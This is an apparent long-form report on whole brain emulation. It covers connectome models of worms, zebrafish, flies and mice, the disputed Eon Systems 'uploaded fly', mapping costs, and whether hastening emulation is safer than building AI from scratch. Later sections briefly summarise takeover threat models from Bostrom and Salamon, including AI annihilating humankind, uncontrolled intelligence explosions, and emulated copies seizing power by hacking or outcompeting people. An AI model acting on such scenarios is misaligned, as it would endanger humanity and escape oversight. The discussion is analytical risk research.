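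Other researchers have trained artificial neural networks to predict the worm's neural activity from its recent past, without modeling the underlying biology. These networks are simulations by the definitions used here. Networks trained on recordings from 284 worms made good predictions about 20 seconds ahead. Predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from around 8,400 worms, if the trend in the data holds.

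A group of worm researchers proposed in 2023 to settle the matter by systematically stimulating every neuron and measuring how the others respond. They expect this to take thousands of hours of experiments. That seems worth the effort, because if complete data on 300 neurons didn't produce a faithful emulation of the worm, there would be little reason to expect a mouse emulation to do better.

### The zebrafish larva

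A zebrafish larva is transparent, so a microscope can record nearly its whole brain at once. Researchers breed larvae whose neurons contain a protein that glows when calcium rises, as it does when a neuron is active. They first recorded about 80,000 neurons this way in 2013, imaging the brain roughly once per second.

ZAPBench, a benchmark released in 2025, used this method to record more than 70,000 neurons in one larva for two hours. The larva, its head held still, watched moving patterns and flashes in nine conditions, each designed to prompt a different kind of behaviour. Recordings from its motor nerves let the display respond when it tried to swim. Modellers train their programs on about 70% of the data from eight conditions, then try to predict brain activity in the rest of that data and in the ninth condition, which is left out of training.

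This is the first standardised test of its kind, and the early results are modest. A program that worked on the raw video beat programs that used a separate trace for each neuron when both were given a short stretch of past activity, but they did about equally well with a longer one. In the unfamiliar condition, predictions one step ahead held up better than predictions further ahead. Training the video program on two other larvae first didn't help.

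A program could score highly on ZAPBench without being an emulation, because it needn't contain any simulated neurons or connections. Even perfect predictions of the recordings would miss individual spikes, because the fastest neurons in a larva fire roughly a hundred times for each image the microscope takes. Researchers have filmed the voltage of 25,000 to 33,000 neurons fast enough to capture spikes, at more than 200 images a second, but they have published data from only one fish.

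The benchmark should become more informative once researchers finish the connectome of the same larva, which Zanichelli and colleagues expected in late 2026. Modellers could then compare programs that use the wiring with programs that don't, to measure how much it improves the predictions. Another team has already imaged a whole larval brain at synaptic resolution. Software has traced its neurons and detected its synapses, but people will probably need a few more years to finish correcting the tracing.

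Existing models cover only parts of what a larva does. One team mapped about 3,000 neurons and 75,000 synapses in the brainstem of a single fish and built a very simple model from the wiring. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position, as measured in 20 other fish. simZFish, a model of how larvae hold their place in a current by watching their surroundings go past, controls a virtual fish and a swimming robot. Each of its units stands for a whole population of similar neurons, and its builders inferred the connections from activity and behaviour. The robot can hold its position in moving water by sight alone. That is impressive robotics, but it is little evidence that the larva does it the same way.

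### The fruit fly's wiring

Researchers know the fruit fly's wiring much better than its activity. Air-filled tubes run through its brain and scatter light, so single neurons below the surface are hard to pick out. But the brain is only 0.04 cubic millimetres, small enough to slice and image completely. In October 2024, the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Proofreading it took 33 person-years. In 2018, reconstructing one neuron took over 11 hours of human work on average, and FlyWire's methods reduced this to about 19 minutes of proofreading per neuron.

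FlyWire's map stops at the neck, so it leaves out the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which coordinates the legs and wings. In 2025, another group released a proofread connectome of a male fly's entire central nervous system, with about 166,000 neurons, 33,000 of them in the nerve cord. A second project has imaged a female's entire central nervous system and is still reconstructing it.

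Biologists now routinely use these maps to study particular behaviours. *A comprehensive mechanosensory connectome reveals a somatotopically organized neural circuit architecture* (Calle-Schuler, Santana-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) uses a reconstruction of a full adult fly brain to study how a fly aims its legs at the part of its head that was touched. This is one of thousands of circuits that a complete emulation would have to get right.

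### A model of the whole fly brain

The most convincing evidence that a connectome can predict behaviour comes from Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. They turned 127,400 neurons from FlyWire's map into a running model of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, with a second equation for the synapses:

dV/dt = (g − (V − V₀)) / T

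dg/dt = −g / τ

The first equation is the one given earlier, with V₀ set to −52 millivolts and the input term RI replaced by g, the combined effect of recent spikes from other neurons. When an excitatory neuron fires, g in each downstream neuron rises by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between them. When an inhibitory neuron fires, g falls by the same amount. g then decays with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds, while the voltage drifts back to rest with a time constant T of 20 milliseconds. A neuron fires when its voltage reaches −45 millivolts. By these equations, a resting neuron needs simultaneous spikes through about 160 excitatory synapses to fire.

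The team took the number of synapses from the connectome and the signs from software that recognises neurotransmitters in electron microscope images. Most other values came from earlier experiments and models. The team fitted only the 0.275 millivolts, choosing it so that strong activity in the fly's sugar-sensing neurons would make a motor neuron called MN9 fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the proboscis, the mouthpart the fly extends to feed.

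The team made some of the model's sensory neurons fire and tracked where the activity spread. Sugar-sensing neurons firing at 100 spikes a second activated MN9 every time. When the team randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only one of 100 attempts. This control rules out the possibility that almost any network of this size would connect sugar to feeding.

The model also made some surprising predictions, which experiments confirmed. It predicted that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e, which biologists had thought attracted flies to food, would suppress feeding, but not strongly enough to stop a fly from eating very sweet food. Both predictions held when the team activated the neurons with light in real flies. In a separate circuit that controls grooming of the antennae, the model predicted that one group of touch neurons would fail to activate a cell it connects to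 directly, and recordings from flies confirmed this.

Shiu and colleagues report that 91% of the 164 predictions they tested were correct. Most of the 164 came from a single experiment, in which they activated 106 types of neuron one at a time and checked whether the fly extended its proboscis. The model predicted that 11 types would cause this, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 wouldn't, but four did. That is 95% correct, but a model that always predicted no effect would have scored 87%, because 92 of the 106 types had none. The model identified 10 of the 14 types that had an effect. Across the other experiments, its accuracy was 84%.

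Those are good results for a model with one fitted parameter. They mostly show whether, rather than how much, particular neurons affect feeding or grooming. They don't measure how closely the whole model resembles a fly's brain, and nobody has tested most of the model.

Some of the errors have a clear cause. In the model, every neuron is silent until something activates it, so inhibiting a neuron has no effect unless another input is driving it. A real brain is always active, and one neuron can excite another indirectly by silencing a cell that inhibits it. This is probably why the model missed an effect of a cell type called Phantom on feeding. It also missed the role of another cell type, Usnea, which seems to depend on neuropeptides that the model doesn't include. The model also has no gap junctions, update rules, or internal states such as hunger.

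### Eon Systems' virtual fly

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to groom itself, and then eats, alongside a display of brain activity. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced that the company had "uploaded a fruit fly". According to Futurism, co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross said the video showed "a copy of a biological brain" making a body move. That copy is mainly the 2024 model by Shiu, who now works at Eon.

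Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more careful. It describes four steps that repeat every 15 milliseconds of simulated time. First, events in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activate sensory neurons in the brain model. The activity then spreads through the connectome. Next, the program reads a few of the descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, and turns their activity into simple instructions. Finally, the body moves.

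The body is NeuroMechFly, an existing physical simulation of a fly with 87 joints. Eon slightly modified the control software that comes with it, which was trained to imitate how real flies walk. The table shows each part's contribution separately.

| Behaviour | What the connectome model contributes | What the body software contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | one type of neuron sets the forward speed | all the leg movements |
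| Turning | two types of neuron set the direction | all the leg movements |
| Grooming | descending neurons signal when to groom | the grooming movements |
| Feeding | MN9 signals when to feed | the feeding movements |
| Seeing | visual neurons respond, with little effect on behaviour | simulated eyes |
| Escaping | neurons that detect approaching objects activate escape neurons | nothing yet |

A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which work in groups, and the nerve cord turns their signals into coordinated movement. Eon reads only a handful of these neurons and doesn't model the nerve cord. The team also chose by hand how strongly each neuron's activity should affect the body, for example how much faster the fly should turn when a steering neuron fires more. The company compares this to predicting where a car will go from its steering wheel and pedals. That's a fair comparison,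 but it also means that most of what looks lifelike in the video comes from the simulated body rather than the brain model.

Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains in detail why the fly's behaviour on screen can't show whether the brain model is accurate. The video would look much the same if someone replaced the connectome with a short script that makes the fly groom if it is dusty, feed if it touches sugar, and otherwise walk.

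Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her colleagues posted a preprint that made a similar point by experiment. They connected a model of the worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, to translate the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs. The fly learned to walk, although worms have no legs. Srinivas Turaga, who works on brain models at the Janelia Research Campus, thinks any random network connected to NeuroMechFly this way might produce a walking fly.

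Eon may not have built its fly the same way. The Transmitter reports that Eon used reinforcement learning to join the parts, but Eon says that its walking software learned by imitation and that the connections between brain and body were set by hand. If Eon's account is right, a random network would probably do worse in its fly than in Brunton's. In the 2024 experiments, shuffling the connections almost always stopped sugar from activating MN9, so a fly with shuffled wiring would probably walk over the food without eating it. Eon could easily test this by running its fly with a shuffled connectome. The objection about the script would still apply, because it doesn't depend on how anyone trained the software.

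Shiu has largely accepted the criticism. He told The Transmitter that the fly is "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Andregg has argued instead that uploading comes in degrees. Preserving Hope replies that, on this view, any model that uses real wiring is a partial upload, including Shiu's 2024 model before Eon gave it a body.

Eon has built a useful test platform, since a brain model in a loop with a body can fail in ways that a model on its own can't. But almost all the evidence that the brain model works still dates from 2024. Wissner-Gross wrote that the question for the mouse is now "one of scale, not of kind", but nobody has the mouse's wiring, the recordings or a brain model to connect to a body.

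### The mouse

A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly. The MICrONS consortium has densely mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, the largest piece of mouse brain mapped this way so far. That piece contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and the data take up more than a petabyte. By January 2025, people had proofread just over 1,700 of its axons.

The sample is especially valuable because the researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons in the living mouse over nearly 20 hours before they sliced the tissue, so they can compare what a neuron did with how it was connected. Recording a whole mouse brain this way would be difficult, because scattered light prevents microscopes from resolving cells deeper than about 1.5 millimetres. Researchers have recorded up to a million neurons near the surface, at two images a second. Zanichelli and colleagues see no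 foreseeable way to record the rest, so modellers would have to infer much of a mouse's neural activity from structure, as they would for a human.

In 2023, the US National Institutes of Health began a $150 million programme to develop tools for mapping larger volumes. Two of its projects aim for about 10 cubic millimetres each, or 2 to 3% of a mouse brain. Changes in the agency's priorities seem to have disrupted one of them in early 2025, although its technical work has continued.

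Models of the mouse brain cover small regions. In 2020, researchers at the Allen Institute modelled part of the visual cortex with about 52,000 detailed neurons, surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones. They fed it simulated images of moving stripes and compared its firing rates and preferences for direction with recordings from mice. From this comparison they made several predictions about how the circuit is wired, and independent experiments later confirmed some of them. In a further study, researchers found that the model failed to match a different kind of electrical measurement. They corrected this by changing the connection strengths and adding feedback from other regions. A model can evidently reproduce many features of a circuit's activity while still having the wrong connections.

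### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

The Blue Brain Project ran into this problem on a much larger scale. It set out in 2005 to build a digital rodent brain, well before anyone could map cortex densely. Its most recent large model covers 36 cubic millimetres of rat cortex and includes 14.2 billion synapses and 4.2 million neurons, about 2% of a rat's neurons.

The researchers had no connectome, so they generated one. They filled a virtual volume with copies of known neuron shapes, in realistic numbers, and placed synapses wherever the branches of two neurons came close enough. They then deleted connections until the density matched measurements from real tissue. The model's neurons have many compartments and realistic ion channels. Its activity resembles recordings from living rats, both at rest and when the researchers simulate whisker movement.

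Critics object that this gives a brain that is realistic only on average. Real neurons may follow more specific rules about which neighbours they connect to that the model leaves out. The model's settings are also uncertain, since other combinations could match the recordings equally well. The team also freely filled gaps in the rat data with data from mice, and gaps in the data on one part of the cortex with data from another. This was reasonable given what was available in 2005, but no amount of computing power could have made up for the missing wiring data.

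The European Union's Human Brain Project adopted related goals in 2013, with a budget of around €1 billion over a decade. Schons says Blue Brain produced useful tools and data, but several of its original goals proved harder than expected. He argues that conditions have changed, because no computational model of a worm existed when Blue Brain began. That is a good reason to expect better models of small animals, but the same obstacle remains for the rat, because nobody has mapped its brain either.

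### Human tissue and a model with 86 billion neurons

The largest human brain sample mapped at synaptic resolution is a cubic millimetre of cortex. Researchers have fully proofread 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. A whole human brain has about 1.2 million times the sample's volume.

The largest brain simulation so far has as many neurons as a human brain. Researchers at Fudan University ran it in 2024 for about five minutes of simulated time, which would have taken around ten hours of real time. This run can easily give the impression that human brain emulation is close and needs only faster computers.

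But the researchers had no human connectome. As Schons explains in Asimov Press, they estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one of the researchers, which is far too coarse to show individual neurons or synapses. They also gave each neuron only about 600 synapses on average, a fifth to a tenth as many as a real neuron has.

A model's neuron count is a poor measure of how closely it emulates a brain, because adding neurons is comparatively easy. With enough chips, a programmer can run 86 billion copies of the same equation without knowing anything about a particular brain. The Fudan model has about 630 million times as many neurons as BAAIWorm but much less detail about each one, and its connections are mostly guesses. It was a good test of how well supercomputers handle a network of that size. Zanichelli and colleagues rated models on ten dimensions and found that none scored highly on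 all of them, and that some features of real brains didn't appear in any model.

### What mapping costs

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and that recent zebrafish projects cost around $100 per neuron. The cost per neuron fell partly because microscopes got faster and software took over most of the tracing. Total costs haven't fallen, because the brains being mapped have got bigger. At these prices, the worm's 300 neurons cost about $5 million, and a zebrafish larva's 100,000 cost about $10 million.

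Mouse neurons are larger and have more complicated shapes, so correcting their tracing takes longer. Schons puts the current cost at more than $1,000 per neuron, which would come to over $70 billion for a whole mouse brain.

The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, published a lower estimate in 2023, which Schons summarises in Asimov Press. Imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and take about five years with 20 electron microscopes. Human proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, and the whole project could take up to 17 years. Proofreading therefore accounted for over 95% of the cost, so any method that greatly reduced it would greatly lower the estimate.

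Schons now thinks that the mouse connectome could take about five years and cost $100 million, or roughly $1.40 per neuron. He bases this on three techniques described earlier:

- Expansion microscopy would replace electron microscopes with cheaper light microscopes. One light-sheet design has already imaged whole mouse brains in a day per colour, though not finely enough to trace every neuron.
- Protein barcodes would reduce the need for proofreading. E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, tested a set of 18 proteins on mouse tissue. Software could match fragments of a neuron across gaps of hundreds of micrometres, and automatic tracing became eight times more accurate than with a single colour.
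- PATHFINDER, Google's tracing system, would speed up the proofreading that remains. Schons credits it with a rate of about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour.

All three address real bottlenecks, but $100 million still looks optimistic. If PATHFINDER's rate refers to hours of human work, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would need about 7.4 million hours of proofreading. Even at $20 an hour, that would cost nearly $150 million, not including microscopes. The barcodes would have to eliminate much of this work, and nobody has yet combined them with PATHFINDER and high-resolution expansion across a large volume.

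Current projects are also far more expensive. One of the US projects had a budget of $33 million for 10 cubic millimetres, which would scale to about $1.7 billion for a whole mouse brain. That probably overstates the eventual cost, since part of the money went to developing methods that later projects could reuse. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a comprehensive mouse programme to cost somewhere between $100 million and the billions. Schons' figure is at the bottom of that range and depends heavily on whether the barcodes work at scale. E11 Bio's test covered about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, or one fifty-thousandth of a mouse brain.

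## Why emulation is discussed with AI and synthetic biology as risky to speed up

A donor who paid for a mouse connectome would probably bring human emulation closer, even if that wasn't the goal. Funders usually assume that faster science is good, but people who study existential risk make exceptions, most often for AI and synthetic biology (the design and construction of new biological parts and organisms). They mention emulation less often, and usually as part of a discussion of AI.

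Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, names all three, though in a long list that also includes nuclear war, self-replicating nanotechnology and asteroid impacts. He worries that the makers of an AI might "give it goals that lead it to annihilate humankind". He also fears that "a tyrant, terrorist, or lunatic" could create a deadly virus that is slow to cause symptoms. For emulation, he describes the danger of "one upload reaching superhuman levels of intelligence" while everyone else stays roughly as they are, and then stopping others from doing the same.

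Later lists mostly leave emulation out. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a policy brief that Bostrom helped write, covers synthetic biology, geoengineering, AI, and manufacturing without central factories. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008) didn't ask about emulation either, although they published their emulation roadmap the same year. Beckstead's *Differential Technological Development* (2015), written for the funder now called Coefficient Giving, comes closer. It lists neuroscience with bioengineering, AI, and several other fields that could change humanity's long-term future for better or worse, but neuroscience is far broader than emulation. No settled list includes all three, so the case for treating emulation like AI and synthetic biology depends on what it has in common with them.

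### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Bostrom's 2002 paper also introduced the term differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. In biology, for example, he would promote vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

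Bostrom largely accepts the common objection that a feasible and profitable technology is probably impossible to prevent altogether. He thinks bans are especially likely to fail when the technology requires neither rare materials nor large manufacturing plants. But he argues that people can still affect how fast each technology develops, and potentially which comes first. If a new virus and its vaccine are both on the way, the order in which they arrive could determine how many people die, even if they are only a few years apart.

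Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks Bostrom's general argument gives up on bans too easily. He compares bans to the locks on his house, which are worth having even though they wouldn't stop a determined burglar. Public opposition didn't stop nuclear power, but it plausibly stopped or greatly delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them too costly to develop. He also mentions ASML, which has a near-monopoly on advanced machines for printing computer chips. The United States has used that monopoly to restrict what China can buy, and Nielsen thinks a competitor might need well over a decade to catch up. Emulation looks easier to delay than Bostrom's argument suggests, because a human scan would require thousands of specialised microscopes.

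Nielsen's more serious objection is that people often can't agree on which technologies are protective. Some well-informed people tell him that brain-computer interfaces are obviously defensive, since they might help humans keep up with AI. Others find them obviously dangerous, since companies or governments might use them to influence people's minds.

Such judgments can change quickly. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom counted superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies most worth hastening. He argued that people would have to face its dangers sooner or later, and that it would help them deal with nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would agree today. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a summary of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* written for an online reading group, Bostrom himself came to think that faster progress in computer hardware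 would probably be bad, partly because it would bring machine intelligence sooner.

In the 2002 paper, Bostrom generally wanted superintelligence to come before nanotechnology, with one possible exception for emulation. Nanotechnology would make brains much easier to copy, so the order might have to be reversed if it mattered that superintelligence came from copied brains.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues divide protective technologies more precisely into three types. Safety technologies modify a dangerous technology to make it less harmful. Defensive technologies protect against it without changing it. Substitutes provide similar benefits at lower risk, as low-emission energy sources do. Their main examples of dangerous technologies are synthetic biology and AI. In their terms, emulation would be a substitute for de novo AI, which engineers design and train instead of copying from a brain,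 but only if emulation is safer. If it isn't, it would be another dangerous technology. They add that the approach works only where someone can foresee a technology's effects and change its timing. For emulation, changing the timing looks easier than foreseeing the effects, because the field is so small.

There is also a more general case for going slowly. In *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*, Tomasik imagines people in the Middle Ages developing technology so fast that they reached the verge of building general AI. Their institutions would have improved quickly too, but not as much as they did over the following centuries. He also gives the counterargument that conditions are fairly good now, and that waiting might mean building AI during another cold war. Both arguments apply largely unchanged to emulation.

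Tomasik thinks promoting faster computer hardware is probably bad, which matters for choosing how to speed up emulation. Better chips would make emulations cheaper to run, but they would also help AI developers immediately. Better microscopes would help AI developers much less directly, though the knowledge gained from brain maps might still speed up AI.

### Risks that accumulate and risks taken once

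Whether delay makes people safer depends partly on the kind of risk. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains a distinction that Bostrom developed in *Superintelligence*. A state risk comes from being in a particular situation and grows with the time spent there. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk, of which AI is perhaps the clearest example, comes from moving to a new situation and doesn't generally depend on how long the move takes.

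A state risk of 0.2% a year adds up to about 9.5% over 50 years and 4.9% over 25, so a technology that ended the risk 25 years sooner would be very valuable. A step risk of 5% is the same whether people take it in 2040 or 2090, unless they use the extra years to reduce it.

The risk from synthetic biology mostly accumulates. Once many people can make a dangerous pathogen, each year brings another chance that one of them will, until defences are good enough. Emulation looks more like AI, because much of the danger people describe would come with the first emulations. But some would continue afterwards, for example if criminals could steal and misuse copies.

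The EA Forum's page suggests that most existential risk comes from transitions, because human-made risks are much larger than natural ones and tend to be step risks. This argument seems hasty, since nuclear arsenals are human-made and the danger from them grows with every year that countries keep them.

Kenzi Amodei, whose views appear in *Superintelligence 27*, argues that Bostrom may have underestimated the risks of waiting. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but have seen no civilisation spreading among them, so something must prevent nearly all planets from producing one. AI probably isn't the explanation, because a runaway AI that spread through space would be as visible as a spreading civilisation. The explanation might be a danger that arises before AI, in which case the years before AI are riskier than they seem.

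However, the argument is a fairly weak reason to hurry, because the obstacle could just as well be in the past. It might be extremely hard for life to start, and Bostrom wrote in 2002 that the evidence was consistent with such an explanation. A member of the reading group also pointed out that an AI could destroy its makers without leaving their planet.

### How the three technologies compare

The table compares the features that make a technology dangerous to hasten, or costly to hold back.

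| Feature | De novo AI | Synthetic biology | Emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | anyone with the file and enough chips can run a copy | a pathogen copies itself inside its hosts | like AI, but each copy needs thousands of chips |
| Possible users | few can build the best systems, many can use them | potentially small groups | very few could make the first one |
| Defences | unproven for very capable systems | may lag behind new pathogens | unproven, and mostly the same as for AI |
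| Undoing a mistake | possible until copies escape | very hard after release | possible until copies escape |
| Visibility of progress | large data centres, but abilities are hard to predict | small laboratories are easy to miss | large facilities, with animal brains first |
| Cost of restraint | very high | high, especially in medicine | lower for now |

Emulation most resembles AI in how easily people could copy it. Bostrom notes that both could reproduce almost instantly if they had the resources. On the estimates given earlier, each emulation would at first need at least 10,000 advanced chips, so someone who stole the file might be unable to run it. Emulation resembles synthetic biology only loosely here, because a pathogen needs no chips, spreads whether or not anyone wants it to, and can't be switched off.

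The 2014 policy brief from the Future of Humanity Institute explains why biology may be harder to control than nuclear weapons. A bomb requires uranium-235 or plutonium-239, which are rare, whereas the equipment and knowledge for engineering a virus may be modest. According to the brief, a single undetected terrorist group could plausibly engineer one once the technology exists. *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe* (Shovelain and Turchin, 2018) treats this as a general trend in which technologies become more dangerous and reach more people as they get cheaper, with artificial viruses and AI as examples. The two dangers can also make each other worse. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that widely available AI with a virologist's skills would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe.

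By contrast, only a government, a very large company or an extremely rich donor could pay for the first human scan, even with the cheapest methods researchers have proposed. But the scan is a one-off expense. After that, the main cost would be running the copies, and that cost would fall as chips improved. Nielsen observes that tiny teams can often outperform a leading AI system a few years after an enormous team built it. Emulation might spread in a similar way, although scanning a new person would still require the microscopes.

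Defences can lag badly in biology. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice accidentally produced a form of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. They soon published their results. Bostrom uses this to show how hard it is to contain information from open research. A brain scan would be just as hard to withdraw after publication. But while an emulation remained on computers its operators controlled, they could pause it or restore an earlier saved version, which is impossible with a virus that has left the laboratory.

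Emulation differs from AI and synthetic biology mostly in how visible its progress would be. On the most optimistic estimate given earlier, scanning a human brain within ten years would take about 1,600 microscopes running constantly, which would be hard to buy and house unnoticed. Researchers would also almost certainly emulate smaller animals first. If they produced a convincing mouse emulation, people would know that a human one might be next, probably years in advance. AI developers need large buildings too, but they often learn what a system can do only after they have trained it.

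This advantage has limits. The reaction to Eon's virtual fly suggests that people can easily misjudge a milestone. Bostrom expects emulation to progress less abruptly than AI might, but *Superintelligence 27* disputes this. Change could be sudden because an unfinished emulation may do no useful work, while a finished one could take on many human jobs. Steady progress in the laboratory could have almost no economic effect for decades and then a very large one.

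One could argue for hurrying animal emulations so that people take human emulation seriously while there is still time. Tomasik discusses a similar argument about artificial consciousness, which he says Bostrom calls "second-guessing". Both are sceptical of it because it can justify any speed. Slower progress leaves more time to think, while faster progress supposedly makes people think harder.

Holding back emulation would also sacrifice less than holding back AI or synthetic biology, at least today. AI is already a huge industry, and synthetic biology promises better medicines and vaccines. Emulation has almost no customers and few companies to lobby against regulation, although a broad restriction on brain mapping would hurt ordinary neuroscience. Delay matters more to people who care mainly about those alive now, because advanced technology might save some of them from dying, and if it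 were delayed by a few decades it would come too late for many.

### Beckstead's model

Beckstead tried to work out when speeding up a dangerous technology could lower total risk. He built his model for AI, using the 2008 survey.

Sandberg and Bostrom asked participants at a conference in Oxford to estimate the chances of various disasters before 2100. The median estimate for human extinction from all causes was 19%. For extinction caused by superintelligent AI it was 5%, the same as for nanotechnology weapons. It was 4% for wars and 2% for the single worst engineered pandemic. Some participants wanted governments to avoid funding technologies like AI, while others proposed crash programmes to make sure these technologies ended up in the right hands.

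The model spreads the other 14 percentage points evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100. It also assumes that safely developed AI would reduce all other extinction risks to almost nothing. Each year sooner that AI arrives therefore removes about 0.16 percentage points (14/85) of other risk. The gain disappears if hurrying raises AI's own risk by the same amount, from 5% to about 5.16%, a relative increase of 3.3%.

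| AI arrives sooner by | Other risk avoided | Increase in AI risk that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.16 points | 3.3% of its value |
| 5 years | 0.82 points | 16.5% of its value |
| 10 years | 1.65 points | 32.9% of its value |

The model doesn't include an estimate of how much hurrying would raise the risk from AI. Beckstead supposes, for example, that 20 more years of safety research would halve that risk, from 5% to 2.5%. Each lost year of research would then add an average of 0.125 percentage points, which is below the break-even point of 0.16, so hurrying would make people slightly safer. If research could achieve the same reduction in less than about 15 years, hurrying would be harmful. Beckstead concludes that the overall effect is unclear.

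How much AI's risk could rise for each year of speedup before the gain disappeared depends heavily on how dangerous AI is compared with all other risks combined. If AI is a tenth as dangerous, the limit is an 11.8% increase. If it is ten times as dangerous, the limit is 0.12%.

Estimates of AI's risk have risen since 2008. The 2014 policy brief cites leading AI researchers who gave a 7% chance of an extremely bad outcome. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120 at about 10%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the survey's, because they include outcomes other than extinction and Ord's covers a longer period. But if we put 10% into the model for AI and leave the other risks at 14 points, the threshold halves to about 1.6% a year.

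The figure for other risks is also shaky. Sandberg and Bostrom recommended taking the results "with a grain of salt", partly because the results excluded people who skipped a question, some of whom may have meant zero. The individual risks add up to about 17.6%, not 19%, even though the 17.6% counts nuclear war twice. Nanotechnology accounts for 5.5 points, so someone who considered that danger negligible would put other risks at roughly 8.5 points, and the threshold for AI would fall from 3.3% to 2%.

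Beckstead himself has little confidence in the survey's numbers, and he lists several other problems. Risks from future technologies probably won't be spread evenly over time, and they seem small at present. This matters a lot if AI is close, because hurrying would then remove only the safer years. Hurrying also wouldn't affect a danger that would arrive after AI anyway. Preparation might be more productive in some years than in others, and more useful once people can see what kind of AI they are dealing with.

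The assumption that safe AI would end other risks is especially doubtful. Beckstead notes that nuclear weapons could remain very destructive. A stronger objection, from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, is that AI could compress decades of scientific and technological progress into years or months, creating many new challenges. The model also leaves out catastrophes short of extinction, which country or company gets AI first, and hardware overhang, meaning a stock of computing power large enough to run a new program very fast or in many copies as soon as it works.

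### Putting emulation in AI's place

The same arithmetic can show what would have to be true for speeding up emulation to reduce risk. The numbers are only illustrative, since the survey had no question about emulation. Suppose emulation arrives before advanced AI, its own extinction risk is 5%, and the other risks, excluding AI, still total 14 percentage points over 85 years.

If emulation ended all of those risks, the threshold would be 3.3% a year, the same as for AI. But the earliest emulations would be few, costly and probably no faster than people. They wouldn't stop wars or pandemics, and might not help much. Emulations would have to become numerous and cheap before they could, and that could take years.

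| Share of other risk that emulation would end | Increase in emulation risk that cancels a one-year gain |
|---|---|
| all | 3.3% of its value |
| half | 1.6% of its value |
| a tenth | 0.33% of its value |

In the last row, an increase from 5% to less than 5.02% would be enough to make hurrying a mistake. In terms of Beckstead's example, waiting would be worthwhile even if people needed 150 years of preparation to halve the risk from emulation. If that risk were 1% instead of 5%, the thresholds would be five times higher, so someone who considers emulation very safe could still reasonably want to hurry.

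AI doesn't fit easily into this calculation. Adding its 5 points to the other risks would raise the first threshold to about 4.5%, but that treats AI as a danger that accumulates each year. If AI is a step risk, earlier emulation would help only by making the later step safer, and the world would still have to go through both transitions. If safe AI came first and ended other risks, it would presumably deal with the risk from emulation too, so hurrying emulation would change very little.

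It is also unclear how many years sooner a donor could make emulation arrive. Beckstead points out that the same research may bring a technology forward by much more if the technology is 20 years away than if it is more than 100 years away. Completing a mouse connectome five years early wouldn't necessarily bring human emulation forward by five years, because the wiring is only part of what researchers need.

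## The case for hastening emulation as a safer route to machine intelligence

People who want to hurry emulation mostly argue that it would be safer than building AI from scratch. They expect someone to build machines at least as capable as humans sooner or later, and nobody yet knows how to give an AI built from scratch reliably good values. A copied human mind would at least start with human values. Few of them think emulation would be the final step, and in the best-known version of the argument, it is a way to gain time.

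### Emulation as a platform for AI research

Anna Salamon set out this version of the case in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman. AGI (artificial general intelligence) roughly means advanced AI. Salamon gives four reasons it could change the world very fast. People could copy a working program onto every suitable computer, and could run it faster as chips got faster. Copies of one program might cooperate much better than people do. And an AI that could do research might improve its own design.

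She thinks most ways of changing the world on that scale would kill us. An AI's goals would have to fall within a narrow range to avoid this, and she compares designing such an AI to threading a needle. She calls emulations "a relatively known quantity" because they would have human goals. She acknowledges the drawback with a picture of marching soldiers.

The first three reasons apply to emulations too, so she doesn't expect a world with emulations to stay as it is. Emulated researchers could design AI faster than biological ones. Competition could favour emulations with useful job skills and little else that people value. Copies of one person might take over by outcompeting everyone else or by hacking.

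But the world without emulations isn't stable either. Salamon lists four permanent states it could end up in: extinction, totalitarianism, an intelligence explosion (an AI rapidly making itself more capable) that people control, and one they don't. She thinks a period with emulations probably makes the good outcomes more likely, mainly because it could give careful people more time.

Her example is the atomic bomb, which the United States had four years before anyone else. Teams racing to build AI have a reason to neglect safety, since a slower team might lose. Suppose the leading team reached emulation four years ahead of its rivals and had enough hardware to run its emulated researchers at a thousand times human speed. The researchers would have 4,000 years of their own time to work on safe AI before a rival caught up.

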